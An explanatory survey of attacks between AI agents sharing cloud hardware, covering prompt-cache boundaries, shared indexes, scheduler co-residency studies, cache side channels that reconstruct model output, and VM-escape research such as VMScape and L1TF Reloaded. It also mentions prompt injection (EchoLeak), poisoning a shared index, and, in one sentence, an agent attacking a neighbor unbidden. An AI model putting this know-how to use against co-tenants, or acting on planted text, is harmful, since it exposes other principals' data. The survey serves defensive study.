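# Attacks between AI agents that share computing infrastructure

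## Agents, principals and the machines they share

An AI agent, or whoever directs it, can use a machine or service it shares with another agent to learn that agent's data, alter its behavior or delay its work. The two agents need never exchange a message, and their owners may not know of each other. They are connected because a cloud provider ran their work on the same processor, sent their prompts to the same model server, or kept their files in the same database. Providers share equipment among customers because most would leave a dedicated machine idle much of the time, and because GPUs, the processors that run large language models, are expensive. Sharing is safe only if the boundaries between customers hold, and researchers were finding gaps in those boundaries long before agents ran on shared machines.

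### The terms

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act in several steps, for example by running code or calling tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop matters for security because an agent working through a task may send the model dozens of prompts, each containing most of what came before, while a chatbot answering one question handles only one. Between prompts, the agent runs programs, opens files and calls outside services. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, notes that agents accumulate conversation histories, retrieved documents, stored computations and credentials for other services. Much of this data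 remains after the task ends.

A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. A tenant is a customer account whose work shares a provider's infrastructure with other accounts. The two often differ. For example, a software company may hold a single account with a cloud provider and use it to run agents for thousands of its own customers, each a separate principal. A trust domain is a group of users or agents that are allowed to see each other's data, and it can be much smaller than an account. A boundary around the account does not separate the software company's customers from each other.

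A host is one physical server. Co-residency (called co-location in some papers) means two tenants' work is running on the same host or GPU at the same time.

A side channel is information that leaks through a by-product of computation, such as timing, rather than through an intended output. In an old apartment building, the shower weakens whenever a neighbor opens a tap because both apartments draw on one pipe. Over a few weeks, an attentive person could work out when the neighbor gets up and when the neighbor is away. Computers have many shared resources that leak information in a similar way. A memory access or a model's reply takes more or less time depending on what somebody else's program has just done, and a program can measure its own delays without breaking any rule. These delays are an indirect and often noisy signal that still needs interpreting.

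Three kinds of boundary come up constantly:

- A process is one running program, to which the operating system gives its own region of memory.
- A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, running on a kernel (the core of the operating system) that other containers use too.
- A virtual machine is a software version of a whole computer, with its own kernel; a microVM is a small one that starts quickly.

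They differ a good deal in strength, but all of them can run on the same physical processor as a stranger's work, so none alone removes the shared channel.

### One request through a hosted platform

Suppose a law firm runs an agent on a commercial cloud platform and asks it to compare a draft contract with the firm's earlier contracts and list the clauses that differ. The request goes through the steps that Pirch and colleagues describe for agents in general. A gateway checks who sent it. The runtime, the program that operates the agent's loop, combines the session history, the agent's stored memory and the descriptions of available tools into one prompt. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit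 on steps.

Each of these steps leaves something on equipment that the firm may be sharing.

| Layer | What the request puts there | Who else may be using it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory of the host | The runtime, the agent's files, any code it executes | Other tenants with work on the same server |
| GPU | The prompt while the model processes it | Other tenants' prompts, or their programs on a rented GPU |
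| Model server and prompt cache | Stored intermediate results for text already processed | Anyone inside the provider's cache boundary |
| Document index | The earlier contracts and the searches over them | Other customers of the same search service |
| Tool server | The details of each tool call, its result, often a credential | Any agent connected to the same tool |

Isolation between agents varies from layer to layer, and sometimes between two products of one company. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that each user session on Amazon's hosted service for agents gets its own microVM, with separate processor, memory and file resources, and that Amazon shuts the microVM down and clears its memory when the session ends. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* describes a second arrangement, with a different security model, in which agents run on Amazon-managed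 servers inside the customer's own account. A single session there can hold several agents, and AWS presents the filesystem they share as a way for them to collaborate. Someone who knows only that an agent runs on AWS therefore can't tell whether another agent can open its files.

If the law firm has the microVM, another tenant's program cannot read the draft contract directly. But a microVM still runs on a physical server, and Forough and colleagues list two things that a tenant in one virtual machine may be able to measure about another. One is the timing of the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The other is contention on the memory bus, the path between processor and memory.

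The prompt then goes to a model server. One copy of a large model normally serves many customers, because loading a separate copy for each would be wasteful. As the model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results, called key-value states, for each token (a word or part of a word). The provider stores these results in a prompt cache, or KV cache, and reuses them when a later request begins with the same text. This saves a lot of computation, since an agent sends its growing history again at every step. According to OpenAI's documentation, the stored states are kept on individual machines, possibly in storage attached to the GPU, in encrypted form and for at most 24 hours. Reuse makes the reply start sooner, and OpenAI discounts the reused text by up to 95%. The sender can see both effects, so it matters whose earlier text a request can match.

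Providers set different boundaries for cache sharing. OpenAI does not share caches across organizations. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, caches are separated by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's organization, on Anthropic's own API and some partner platforms, but only by organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* gives the Azure subscription as the boundary. Some of these boundaries are fairly recent. At least five providers made changes, which included ending cache sharing between organizations, after receiving the findings of *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* in October 2024.

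A boundary at the organization is enough for the law firm if the firm holds the account. But if a legal software company holds one account for two hundred clients, including the firm, the boundary encloses all of them even though each client is a separate trust domain. OpenAI lets such a company attach a separate key to each customer's requests, partly, it says, to help prevent users from testing candidate texts against each other's cache entries. The company has to use the keys, because the provider cannot tell clients apart within one account.

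The agent searches a document index, a database that finds passages by their similarity to a query. If the legal software company keeps all its clients' contracts in one index, a rival firm's contract may well be the closest match. *Securing the Agent* (2026) calls this problem the relevance-authorization gap, meaning that how well a document matches a query doesn't determine whether the person asking may read it. The paper proposes enforcing access rules on the server that runs the search, so that they apply no matter what the model has been manipulated into requesting.

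Tool servers raise a similar problem. A tool server is a program that performs actions for agents, such as looking up a company in a public register. Many agents reach these servers through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One server may act for many principals and handle credentials for all of them. A software mistake that returns one customer's record to another is enough to cause a leak at this layer, without any timing measurement. Processors and GPUs, by contrast, can leak even when every access rule works as designed. The prompt cache shares features of both, because access rules determine who may reuse an entry and timing reveals that somebody did.

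### What an attacker may want

Most research on shared hardware has focused on attacks that aim to learn data. A rival might be satisfied to learn whether a law firm is working on a merger, without seeing the contract itself, and a yes-or-no signal of that kind is usually far easier to obtain than text.

An attacker may instead want to change what the agent does. An attacker who can alter the documents the agent retrieves, the memory it keeps or the numbers its model computes with might cause it to leave the one damaging clause off its list and return a review that looks complete. Unlike a leak, which exposes a secret, this attack leads the victim to act on a wrong answer, possibly without ever finding out.

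An attacker may only want to slow or stop another agent's work. Heavy use of a shared resource can do this, but it can also happen by accident, so intent is hard to prove.

Forough and colleagues name nine security goals for agent systems, which divide along much the same line. Four keep an attacker from learning protected information: confidentiality of inputs, of the model and of memory, and resistance to side channels. The other five guard against tampering, for example by ensuring that the code that runs is the intended code and that nobody has altered a tool call. Availability is not among the nine. Forough and colleagues study confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data from the software around it, including the cloud operator's, and they treat pure denial of service as beyond what it can prevent. Encrypting a virtual machine's memory makes its contents unreadable to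 a neighbor but does not stop that neighbor from saturating the memory bus, so evidence that a defense works against one of an attacker's goals should not count as evidence that it works against another.

### Attacks that need no shared machine

Most public discussion of agent security concerns prompt injection, in which a model follows text in an email, web page or tool result as though it were an instruction. Forough and colleagues cite the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. The sender did not need an account with the victim's cloud provider or need to know where the assistant ran.

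Their survey therefore puts the two threats in separate classes. An external attacker supplies malicious content and controls no privileged software. A compromised co-tenant controls work running beside the victim's and can measure caches, memory traffic or leftover data, but does not control the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. The class is defined without regard to who directs the neighboring work, which could be its principal, a thief who has taken it over or, conceivably, an agent that nobody told to attack. Two further classes cover a malicious cloud operator and a compromised agent inside the victim's own team of agents.

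Defenses against prompt injection do little against attacks through shared hardware, and vice versa. Running each session in its own microVM doesn't stop an agent from following malicious instructions in an email it is supposed to read. A model that reliably ignored such instructions would still leave traces in a processor cache. AWS divides responsibility along the same line, with Amazon responsible for isolating the microVMs at the hardware level and the customer responsible for checking inputs and preventing prompt injection.

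Shared document indexes and agent memories somewhat blur the distinction between prompt injection and infrastructure attacks. If one tenant plants hostile text in a shared index and another tenant's agent later retrieves it, the text acts as a prompt injection. It is also an infrastructure attack, because it reaches the agent through the shared index, and the access rules that would have kept it out of the second tenant's results are part of the infrastructure.

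### Boundaries beyond the customer's reach

Since a customer depends on so many boundaries, it matters who is in a position to fix them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sort deployments by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two agents in an interaction. They distinguish three tiers:

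- Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent and can impose whatever controls it likes.
- Under federated governance, several organizations join a shared environment with agreed rules, which the participants negotiate or a mediating party sets.
- In open environments no central authority exists, and an agent deals with counterparts for whom nobody vouches.

With each step, the deploying organization loses more of the useful controls. Reid and colleagues stress that an organization moves between tiers because of where it chooses to deploy its agents, not because the agents become more capable.

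They focus on how agents affect one another when they interact, but the tiers also apply fairly well to shared machines. They call the medium through which agents interact, such as a network or a file system, a substrate, and argue that governance must cover the substrate as well as the agents on it. A physical server that runs two tenants' work is a fairly literal substrate.

If the law firm owned its servers, it could bar agents working for opposing clients from sharing a host and check that the rule held. On a public cloud, the firm's position is closer to the federated tier, with the provider as the mediating party. The firm has no agreement with the other tenants and cannot inspect them. It can use the settings the provider offers, such as a separate workspace or a dedicated server, but otherwise relies on the provider's assurance that memory has been cleared and other tenants are contained.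 The firm lacks even that assurance when its agent calls a public tool server run by a stranger, and it may not know what machine the tool runs on, who else uses it or whether anyone has reviewed it. A single request can pass through two of these tiers in a few seconds.

AWS warns that its service does not enforce which user belongs to which session, and leaves the customer's own software to keep that record. If the legal software company mixes up two session identifiers, one client's lawyer will end up in another client's session even though the microVM is working as designed.

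## How strangers end up on the same host

The provider's scheduler, the software that assigns work to hosts, chooses the server that runs the law firm's agent, and it may put a stranger's work on the same machine. Schedulers follow rules that save money and start-up time, and these rules make placement predictable enough for other customers to exploit. In four studies published between 2009 and 2025, researchers with ordinary customer accounts got their programs onto the same hosts as their targets, usually for less than $30. In nearly all of the experiments, the targets also belonged to the researchers.

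### Why providers pack customers together

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues explain in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009) that sharing hardware among customers lets a provider get the most from what it has already paid for. The incentive is stronger on serverless platforms, where a customer supplies code and the provider decides when and where to run it. *New Kids* (2026), a study of these platforms, notes that customers often pay only for what they use and that providers usually pool resources among tenants to cut costs. An instance (one running copy of a customer's program) typically costs the customer little or nothing while it waits for work. The provider therefore bears most of the cost of idle capacity, and can reduce it by filling each host with customers who are busy at different times. Amazon's hosted agent service, which runs each session in its own short-lived microVM, has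 a similar pattern of use.

*OrigaMIG* (2026), a paper on placing virtual machines on divided GPUs, reviews earlier mathematical work on packing, including a model for serving customers with as few physical GPUs as possible. Serving the same customers with fewer GPUs means that more of them share each one.

### How a scheduler chooses a host

*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how serverless platforms usually choose a host for a program. The scheduler discards every host that cannot meet the program's requirements, scores the rest on measures such as how busy they are, and picks the highest-scoring one. Providers can add affinity rules, which keep programs that often communicate together, and anti-affinity rules, which spread copies of one program across hosts so that a single hardware failure doesn't stop them all.

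The simplest cause is the way schedulers pack machines. In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) point out that a scheduler may fill one machine before it moves to the next, so customers who arrive at about the same time tend to share a machine. On Google's serverless platform, Cloud Run, Zhao and colleagues typically found ten or eleven copies of the same program on each host that the program used.

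Schedulers also reuse what is already running. Starting an instance from nothing (a cold start) takes time, so a platform keeps an instance for a while after it finishes a request and sends the next request to it. Cloud Run keeps idle instances for up to 15 minutes. After an instance is gone, a host that still has the program's files on its disk can start it again faster than a host that must fetch them. OpenWhisk, an open-source serverless platform, computes an ordered list of hosts from the identity of each function (a small program that runs on request), so the function returns to the same host as long as there is room.

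Zhao and colleagues found that Cloud Run placed repeated launches from one account on largely the same hosts, and that the set of hosts differed between accounts. This helps an attacker whose set overlaps with the victim's, but it keeps most others away from the victim because the scheduler returns them to their own hosts.

Automatic scaling starts more instances of a program when it receives more requests than the existing ones can handle. Under sustained heavy demand, Cloud Run placed some of the new instances outside the account's preferred hosts, apparently to relieve the load there. The number of hosts a customer occupies therefore depends partly on its own traffic. Nobody can predict which hosts the extra instances will reach, but a customer that occupies more hosts is more likely to share one with any given other customer.

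A scheduler can also group programs by what they contain. *PASch*, an experimental academic scheduler, sends each function to a host according to the largest software package it needs, because a host that already holds the package can start the function sooner. Placement then depends on something outsiders may be able to guess. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who exploited this rule, and the success rate was close to 100%.

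Shao and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure Functions ran functions from the same application on the same machines, even after scaling, and ran functions from different applications on different machines. They saw no grouping by package. Grouping by application mostly helps predict which of a customer's own functions will share machines, and by itself is little help in predicting which strangers' functions will run beside them.

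Grouping by account matters more to a company that serves many principals through one account. For their 2018 study, *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Serverless Platforms*, Wang, Li and colleagues launched more than 50,000 function instances on Amazon, Microsoft and Google services. At the time, Amazon's serverless platform could run functions from the same account in one virtual machine. According to a 2021 summary of the study, the researchers tested two outside companies that ran their own customers' code on Amazon, and on at least one of them they needed only a few attempts to get two customers into one virtual machine. The legal software company's two hundred clients could have ended up sharing a virtual machine in the same way.

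### Rented virtual machines, 2008 to 2015

Ristenpart and colleagues studied Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual machines. In 30 trials at three times of day, they started one virtual machine as a target and tried to place another on the same server from a separate account. They succeeded in 12 trials, or 40%, at a cost of a few dollars. Neither the time of day nor the choice of account made a noticeable difference.

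The researchers also searched without a particular victim in mind, using a list of 1,686 public web servers that other customers were running on EC2. Over 18 days, their 1,785 virtual machines landed on only 78 physical servers, where they shared a host with 141 of the listed web servers, or 8.4%. The first 510 virtual machines found 90% of those matches. Amazon's scheduler kept placing the researchers' virtual machines on the same hardware, which limited how much of the fleet they could reach by launching more.

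The 40% figure comes from targets that the researchers had just started themselves, and it would not hold for every customer. They twice managed to share a host with demonstration servers belonging to RightScale, a company that ran its products on EC2. With a second company, rPath, they succeeded once but later failed despite several rounds of attempts. They suspected that the later attempts failed because the target's host was already full.

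Part of the 2009 work relied on network addresses, which revealed much about where a virtual machine sat in Amazon's data centers. In August 2009, AWS (2009) announced Virtual Private Cloud, which gives a customer a set of isolated computing resources. Private networks like this later became standard, and they hid each customer's internal addresses from other customers. Varadarajan and colleagues found that they could no longer map virtual machines from their addresses. But tenants still shared servers, and the researchers could detect them competing for the same hardware.

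Their study covered Amazon EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure, with at least 190 runs on each between December 2014 and February 2015. One account played the victim and another the attacker. To judge whether a result was unusually good for the attacker, they compared it with a reference policy that placed every virtual machine at random. If *v* victim machines occupy *v* of *N* servers and the attacker starts *a* machines, the chance of at least one match under that policy is

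1 − (1 − *v*/*N*)^*a*

With 1,000 servers and ten machines on each side, the formula gives a chance of about 10%. In the best case on each cloud, the researchers succeeded every time, hence their headline figure of a tenfold higher success rate. On Amazon and Google, that result held only in smaller data centers. Under the other conditions they list, success was roughly one and a half to three times as likely as under random placement. Individual runs cost between 14 cents and about $8. With random placement, an attacker would have needed 688 machines instead of ten to match the best case, and would have spent about $114 more.

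Assuming only 1,000 servers raises the attacker's estimated chance under random placement. The smallest Amazon data centers reportedly held 50,000, and the same formula then gives a chance of 0.2%, so the tenfold figure probably understates how far the real schedulers departed from random placement. Packing also varied between providers. In one run on Azure, 16 of the researchers' virtual machines shared a server, while on Amazon no more than two ever did.

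A more serious weakness is that the study used only one victim account per cloud. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the scheduler may have happened to treat that account much like the attacker's. Later work on Cloud Run suggests that results from a single victim account can be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues launched instances there without using any knowledge of the scheduler, they shared no hosts with the victim in four of six combinations of victim account and data center. In the other two, they shared hosts with 81% and 100% of the victim's instances, because the accounts' preferred hosts happened to coincide.

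### Why random placement is not a safe harbor

Varadarajan and colleagues used random placement as their standard of security. It removes the shortcuts that regular placement offers, but it doesn't stop an attacker who keeps trying. In their formula, the chance of a match approaches certainty as *a* grows, and random placement doesn't confine the attacker to a few hosts. Shao and colleagues found in simulation that full randomness was unsafe for this reason. A random scheduler spread a single account's functions over 981 of 1,000 servers.

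Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues (2026) used *Kumo*, a simulator for security on serverless platforms, to compare four schedulers on a cluster of 512 servers with 200 ordinary tenants. Random placement gave the attacker the highest chance of sharing a server with the victim. Two schedulers that favor warm instances delayed the first such overlap by several orders of magnitude, and Double-Dip, which keeps tenants apart, prevented it altogether. All four handled the same workload, so the differences came from the placement rule alone.

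However, the attacker in that comparison did not adapt to the scheduler. In the earlier simulations by Shao and colleagues, an attacker with the right knowledge did well against schedulers that reuse warm hosts. When the researchers deliberately matched attacks with the wrong schedulers, four of the nine combinations never succeeded, however many functions the attacker ran. Predictable placement therefore protects a tenant fairly well only against attackers who do not understand the placement rule. Providers can't count on keeping that rule secret, because customers can infer it by watching where their own programs land.

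### Serverless platforms

The attacker's task looked harder by the time Zhao and colleagues studied Cloud Run, because private networks were widespread and data centers had grown. Serverless customers also have less control over where their code runs than customers who rent virtual machines, who can usually choose a zone within a region and sometimes a type of processor. Serverless instances start and stop with demand, so two customers may share a host for only a few minutes.

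The researchers shared a host with at least one victim instance in every experiment that used what they had learned about the scheduler. They used two of their own accounts as victims in three American data centers. With the default settings, they shared hosts with an average of 61% to 100% of the victim's instances. The 61% came from the largest data center, where placement also varied more between launches. Setting up the attack cost about $23 to $27 per data center.

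Larger data centers offered so little protection partly because a customer's exposure depends on how many servers the particular service uses, not on the tens of thousands that a data center may hold. The researchers found at least 199, 474 and 1,702 hosts running Cloud Run in the three locations, and the attacker's account was present on 53% to 82% of them. An agent platform could run on a small number of hosts even if its provider is very large.

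Stronger isolation on the host did not prevent sharing either. Cloud Run offers an older environment based on containers and a newer one based on lightweight virtual machines. In the newer environment, the attacker shared a host with between 41% and 97% of the victim's instances on average. A virtual machine limits what a neighbor can do on the host, but it does not control whether the scheduler places the neighbor there.

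Shao and colleagues tested the cheapest Azure Functions plan in one American region, using one victim account and one attacker account. All five trials succeeded. On average, the attacker's functions covered 230 machines and shared 1.8 hosts with the victim. The whole investigation, including learning how the scheduler behaved, cost less than $25. The results show that co-residency on Azure was cheap and repeatable at the time, but five trials against one account are too few to give a reliable success rate for customers in general.

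The success rates in the four studies rise from 40% to 100%, but they are not directly comparable. Ristenpart and colleagues counted trials against a single virtual machine. The victims on Cloud Run ran up to 200 instances at once, and the attacker succeeded by sharing a host with any one of them. Part of the increase therefore comes from serverless customers running many instances, which gives strangers many more chances to land beside them than a single rented machine would.

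### What the providers answered, and what the studies left open

A month after announcing its private networks, Amazon responded to the first study with AWS's *MIT and UC San Diego Researchers Publish Report* (2009). The company promised safeguards against the mapping of its data centers, called the side-channel attacks hypothetical, and said they rested on laboratory tests unlike the real EC2. That was only partly right. Ristenpart and colleagues timed a neighbor's keystrokes in a laboratory, but on EC2 itself they detected how busy a neighboring virtual machine was. They did not extract cryptographic keys. Their preferred remedy was to let customers pay for machines they share with nobody.

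Google received the Cloud Run findings in August 2023, classed them as an "abuse risk" and passed them to its Trust & Safety team. Microsoft did not consider the Azure result a vulnerability, saying it already had defenses against side channels. Shao and colleagues reply that those defenses don't change the scheduler, which still lets one customer's work reach another's host. Both positions can be right, because sharing a host gives an attacker little if Microsoft's defenses are complete. If they have a gap, the scheduler won't keep an attacker off the victim's host.

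No researcher in the four studies took a stranger's secrets or tested a service built for agents. Zhao and colleagues assumed that an attacker who had reached the right host could extract data, and Shao and colleagues did not attempt extraction. In both studies the researchers controlled the victim's program as well as the attacker's, so they could confirm from both sides that the two shared a host. An attacker targeting a real law firm would have to recognize the firm's agent among the other programs on the host before the instance ended.

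Varadarajan and colleagues built a test website on EC2 and could tell when they shared a host with one of its servers, using only the access that any visitor has. The signal weakened as they added servers to the site, and with nine it was too faint to use. Attackers may therefore find it easier to share a host with a large, busy service but harder to confirm that they do.

*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) says that cloud providers doubted attackers could overcome these difficulties in practice. It reports the first demonstration of information leaking from one tenant to another on the public Cloud Run service.

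## What leaks through shared processors

Programs that share a processor can leak information to each other in two main ways. One program can time the processor's cache to detect which parts of memory another has been using, and whoever runs it can sometimes infer a secret from the pattern. Transient execution, work that a processor does on a guess and then discards, can expose the contents of memory that a program has no permission to read. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of leak on commercial clouds. The amount of information they obtained depended on the processor's age and how much of it the two programs shared.

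### Why a cache reveals a neighbor's activity

A program gets data quickly if the processor's cache holds a copy, and otherwise has to wait for main memory. It can tell which happened by timing its own reads.

Caches are small, and programs running on the same part of the processor share them. When the law firm's agent opens a contract, the data it loads may push a neighboring program's data out of the cache. If the neighboring program's data then takes longer to read, another program has used that part of the cache. A related method works when two programs use the same software library, because the operating system normally keeps one copy in memory for both. If a piece of the library is unexpectedly fast to read, another program has probably just used it.

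The caches that two programs share depend on where they run. A processor contains several cores, each able to run programs independently. Each core has its own small, fast caches, and all the cores share a larger, slower one. Many processors can also run two programs on one core at the same time, a feature called hyperthreading, and those programs share the core's private caches as well. A provider that keeps different customers' programs on separate cores therefore removes the most detailed signal, but the programs still share the larger cache.

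A cache signal reveals where in memory a program reads, but not the data it reads. It exposes a secret only if the secret affects which memory the program uses, and well-written encryption software prevents that.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leak on Google's Cloud Run in 2025, showing that a cache signal can be detected despite the noise of a live service. Even so, a program there leaks useful information only if its pattern of memory use depends on that information.

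### Reconstructing a model's output

The software that runs language models reads different memory locations for different words. A model produces each token as a number, which the software looks up in a table to find the text. This lookup normally happens on the CPU, even if the model runs on a GPU. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, used the traces these lookups left in a processor cache to reconstruct what models on laptops and desktop computers had written.

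One lookup reveals very little. The researchers could distinguish 64 parts of the core's private cache, while the two models they studied have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Hundreds or thousands of tokens therefore look alike, and a program trained to name the token from a single measurement was right less than 1% of the time. But because tokens arrive in order and form ordinary sentences, the researchers could train another language model to turn a sequence of ambiguous measurements into plausible text.

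An AI judge assessed whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original. It accepted 57% to 87% of reconstructions of complete answers to general questions, depending on the model, computer and software, and 60% to 93% for medical answers. Answers from the model with the smaller vocabulary were easier to reconstruct, as expected if fewer of its tokens look alike.

These rates probably overstate what an observer could rely on. The judge accepted one reconstruction that changed a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. In most of the tests, the researchers also matched cache measurements to existing texts instead of observing a model as it answered. They ran one live test, on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's files and services. Their success rate on opening passages fell from 62% in the equivalent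 controlled test to 30% in the live one, which is still a serious leak for an agent that drafts confidential letters all day.

The attack works only if the spying program runs on the same physical core as the lookup software and can first send its own prompts to the same running model server to learn how that server's table behaves. Any program on a personal computer may be able to do both, but cloud tenants would find it much harder. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, reports that Amazon and Google appear to keep mutually untrusted virtual machines from running on one core at the same time.

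That rule separates virtual machines but not the programs inside them. If the legal software company ran several clients' agents and its own model in one virtual machine, two clients' programs could still run on the same core.

Turning off hyperthreading would stop this attack, but Weiss and colleagues put the performance loss at 25% to 35%. Restarting the model server or rearranging its lookup table makes an attacker's earlier measurements useless, although the attacker can take new ones. Earlier cache attacks on locally run models relied on less common arrangements, such as several programs sharing a model's data. This leak has a weaker signal but is more general, because almost every deployment has a lookup table.

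### How transient execution exposes protected memory

Transient execution can leak data no matter how carefully the victim's program uses memory. Processors predict the result of a check from past behavior and continue, because waiting for every result would leave them idle much of the time. Suppose a program checks that a requested item is in a customer's own list before reading it. If the check has passed a thousand times, the processor starts the next read before the check finishes.

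When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the value and the program never receives it. But the cache still holds whatever the discarded work loaded. If that work loaded one location for a 0 and a different one for a 1, an attacker can learn the bit by timing reads of those locations afterward. The access rule was correct, but the leak happened in the short interval before the processor enforced it.

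Attacks that steer these predictions are called Spectre attacks, and researchers made them public in January 2018. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) reports that nobody has a complete defense, whether a provider separates customers with processes, containers or virtual machines. Providers instead clear the shared parts of the processor when it switches between customers, or keep secrets out of any memory that a wrong prediction could reach.

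### From a virtual machine into the host

Clearing works only if it covers every switch. VMScape, an attack by Graf, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich, used a switch that existing protections had missed. Processors base their predictions on code they have already run, and code from a customer's virtual machine shouldn't affect predictions for the provider's software. On all AMD Zen processors up to the recent Zen 5, the predictor didn't properly separate the customer's code from the provider's, so a customer could influence predictions while the host was running QEMU, a program that many Linux hosts use to operate virtual machines.

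On a host with an AMD Zen 4 processor, VMScape read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second, according to the abstract reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. The researchers needed 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, to locate and extract a disk encryption key, according to a passage quoted in SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. Because the key came from the host's software, the attack broke the boundary between a customer and the provider. It did not go as far as reading a document inside another customer's virtual machine.

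The abstract also names Intel's Coffee Lake processors. The Linux kernel's *VMSCAPE* page lists more Intel processors, from some Skylake models to Alder Lake and newer. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) announcement says existing protections on its processors can deal with the problem.

The researchers reported VMScape in June 2025, and it became public that September. Linux now clears the predictor after a customer's virtual machine runs and before QEMU runs. If the virtual machine resumes without QEMU running, Linux skips the clearing, which helps limit the slowdown. With hyperthreading on, complete protection also requires a separate safeguard that stops two programs on one core from affecting each other's predictions.

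Some providers did not need the fix because Xen, an alternative to the Linux hypervisor, was not affected. Solar Designer (2025) quotes an explanation in a message to a security mailing list. Xen passes requests from virtual machines through queues, so the host software that handles a request is much less likely to run on the same processor core as the virtual machine. Xen also gives that software less access to the host's memory.

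### From one virtual machine into another

Hertogh and colleagues took a secret from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines two weaknesses that had been known since 2018 and that the industry regarded as dealt with.

One of them, L1TF, is a flaw in Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. It lets a virtual machine transiently read any data in the private cache of its core, whoever it belongs to. Intel fixed newer processors in hardware. The complete software fix for older ones is so slow that providers chose faster measures. They empty the cache before a customer's virtual machine runs, and they keep customers who don't trust each other from sharing a core. These measures leave the flaw in place, but an attacker should find nothing useful to read.

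These measures left a gap. The hypervisor can run on one half of a core while a customer's virtual machine runs on the other half, and both use the same cache. Normally the hypervisor loads nothing sensitive at such moments, but the researchers found code in the Linux hypervisor that let a customer make it load other data when the processor predicted wrongly. Programmers had thought such code fairly harmless because it had no way to pass the data on. With L1TF, the attacker's virtual machine could read the data straight from the shared cache.

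The researchers obtained the private key of a web server running in a second virtual machine on Google's servers. Anyone who has such a key can impersonate the website. They recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs, taking 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time was spent on an initial search of the host's memory, which could take anywhere from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took about 25 minutes.

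The attack read about one byte per second, and at that speed roughly half the bytes from Google's servers came out wrong because of a defense that Google has not described publicly. The researchers got around the errors by checking their results for consistency and going back when something didn't fit. When they added virtual machines that constantly used the host's memory, disks and network, all ten further runs still succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours.

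The researchers did all of this with both companies' permission, on entire hosts they had rented, so no other customer's data was at risk. They had no inside information. The companies confirmed that shared hosts use the same hardware and software, so the results are a fair guide to shared hosts of the same type. The results don't cover the work an attacker would need to do to get onto a particular victim's host.

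On Amazon's cloud, the same attack revealed that other virtual machines existed, but nothing inside them. Amazon removes customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space (the memory it can refer to), so a wrong prediction by the processor can't load customers' data. This defense worked without its designers having to foresee the attack, whereas the measures aimed specifically at L1TF failed on both clouds.

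Saidi states in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on Amazon's current virtualization system is not at risk. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) were slightly more cautious. They report in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* that they could still read some of the host's records about another virtual machine, because those records remained in a part of the address space they had not tried at first. They left open whether they could reach any of the customer's own memory in the same way. Amazon sponsored part of the research, as CyberScoop reported, but both companies reproduced the attack on their own clouds.

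Hertogh and colleagues notified Amazon and Google in May 2025 and published their findings that August. Both companies installed a Linux patch that removes the code the attack used. Google also changed its hypervisor on the affected processors so that it normally runs without sensitive data in its address space. When it needs such data, it switches to the full address space and applies protections that take more processing time. Google agreed that the attack had directly threatened its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud program had given.

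The patch is the weakest of these fixes. The code it removes follows a common pattern, checking a list and then reading from it, and no tool can reliably find every dangerous instance. Google tried to remove such code from the Linux hypervisor in 2020, but the researchers still found a usable example. Retiring the older processors would eliminate L1TF, but providers keep servers in use for many years and don't publish how many vulnerable ones remain. Customers who rent virtual machines can often avoid the older processors by choosing a newer machine type, but serverless customers usually can't.

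Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of development and testing, even though Google had been watching for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018.

### Thousands of tenants in one process

Google and Amazon give each of these customers a separate virtual machine. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs close to their users, instead puts thousands of customers in a single process. It relies on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, to confine each program, called a Worker, to its own region of memory. A Worker can start very quickly because it doesn't need its own process. But the operating system treats all the customers as one program, and if the processor wrongly predicts the result of one of V8's checks, it can access another customer's data.

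*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that browser makers faced the same problem and gave up on protecting a shared process from Spectre. Browsers now put different websites in separate processes. Cloudflare considered the overhead too high for Workers and instead tried to make attacks impractically slow. Schwarzl and colleagues list chatbots among the typical uses of platforms like Workers, but they experimented only on ordinary Workers, not agents.

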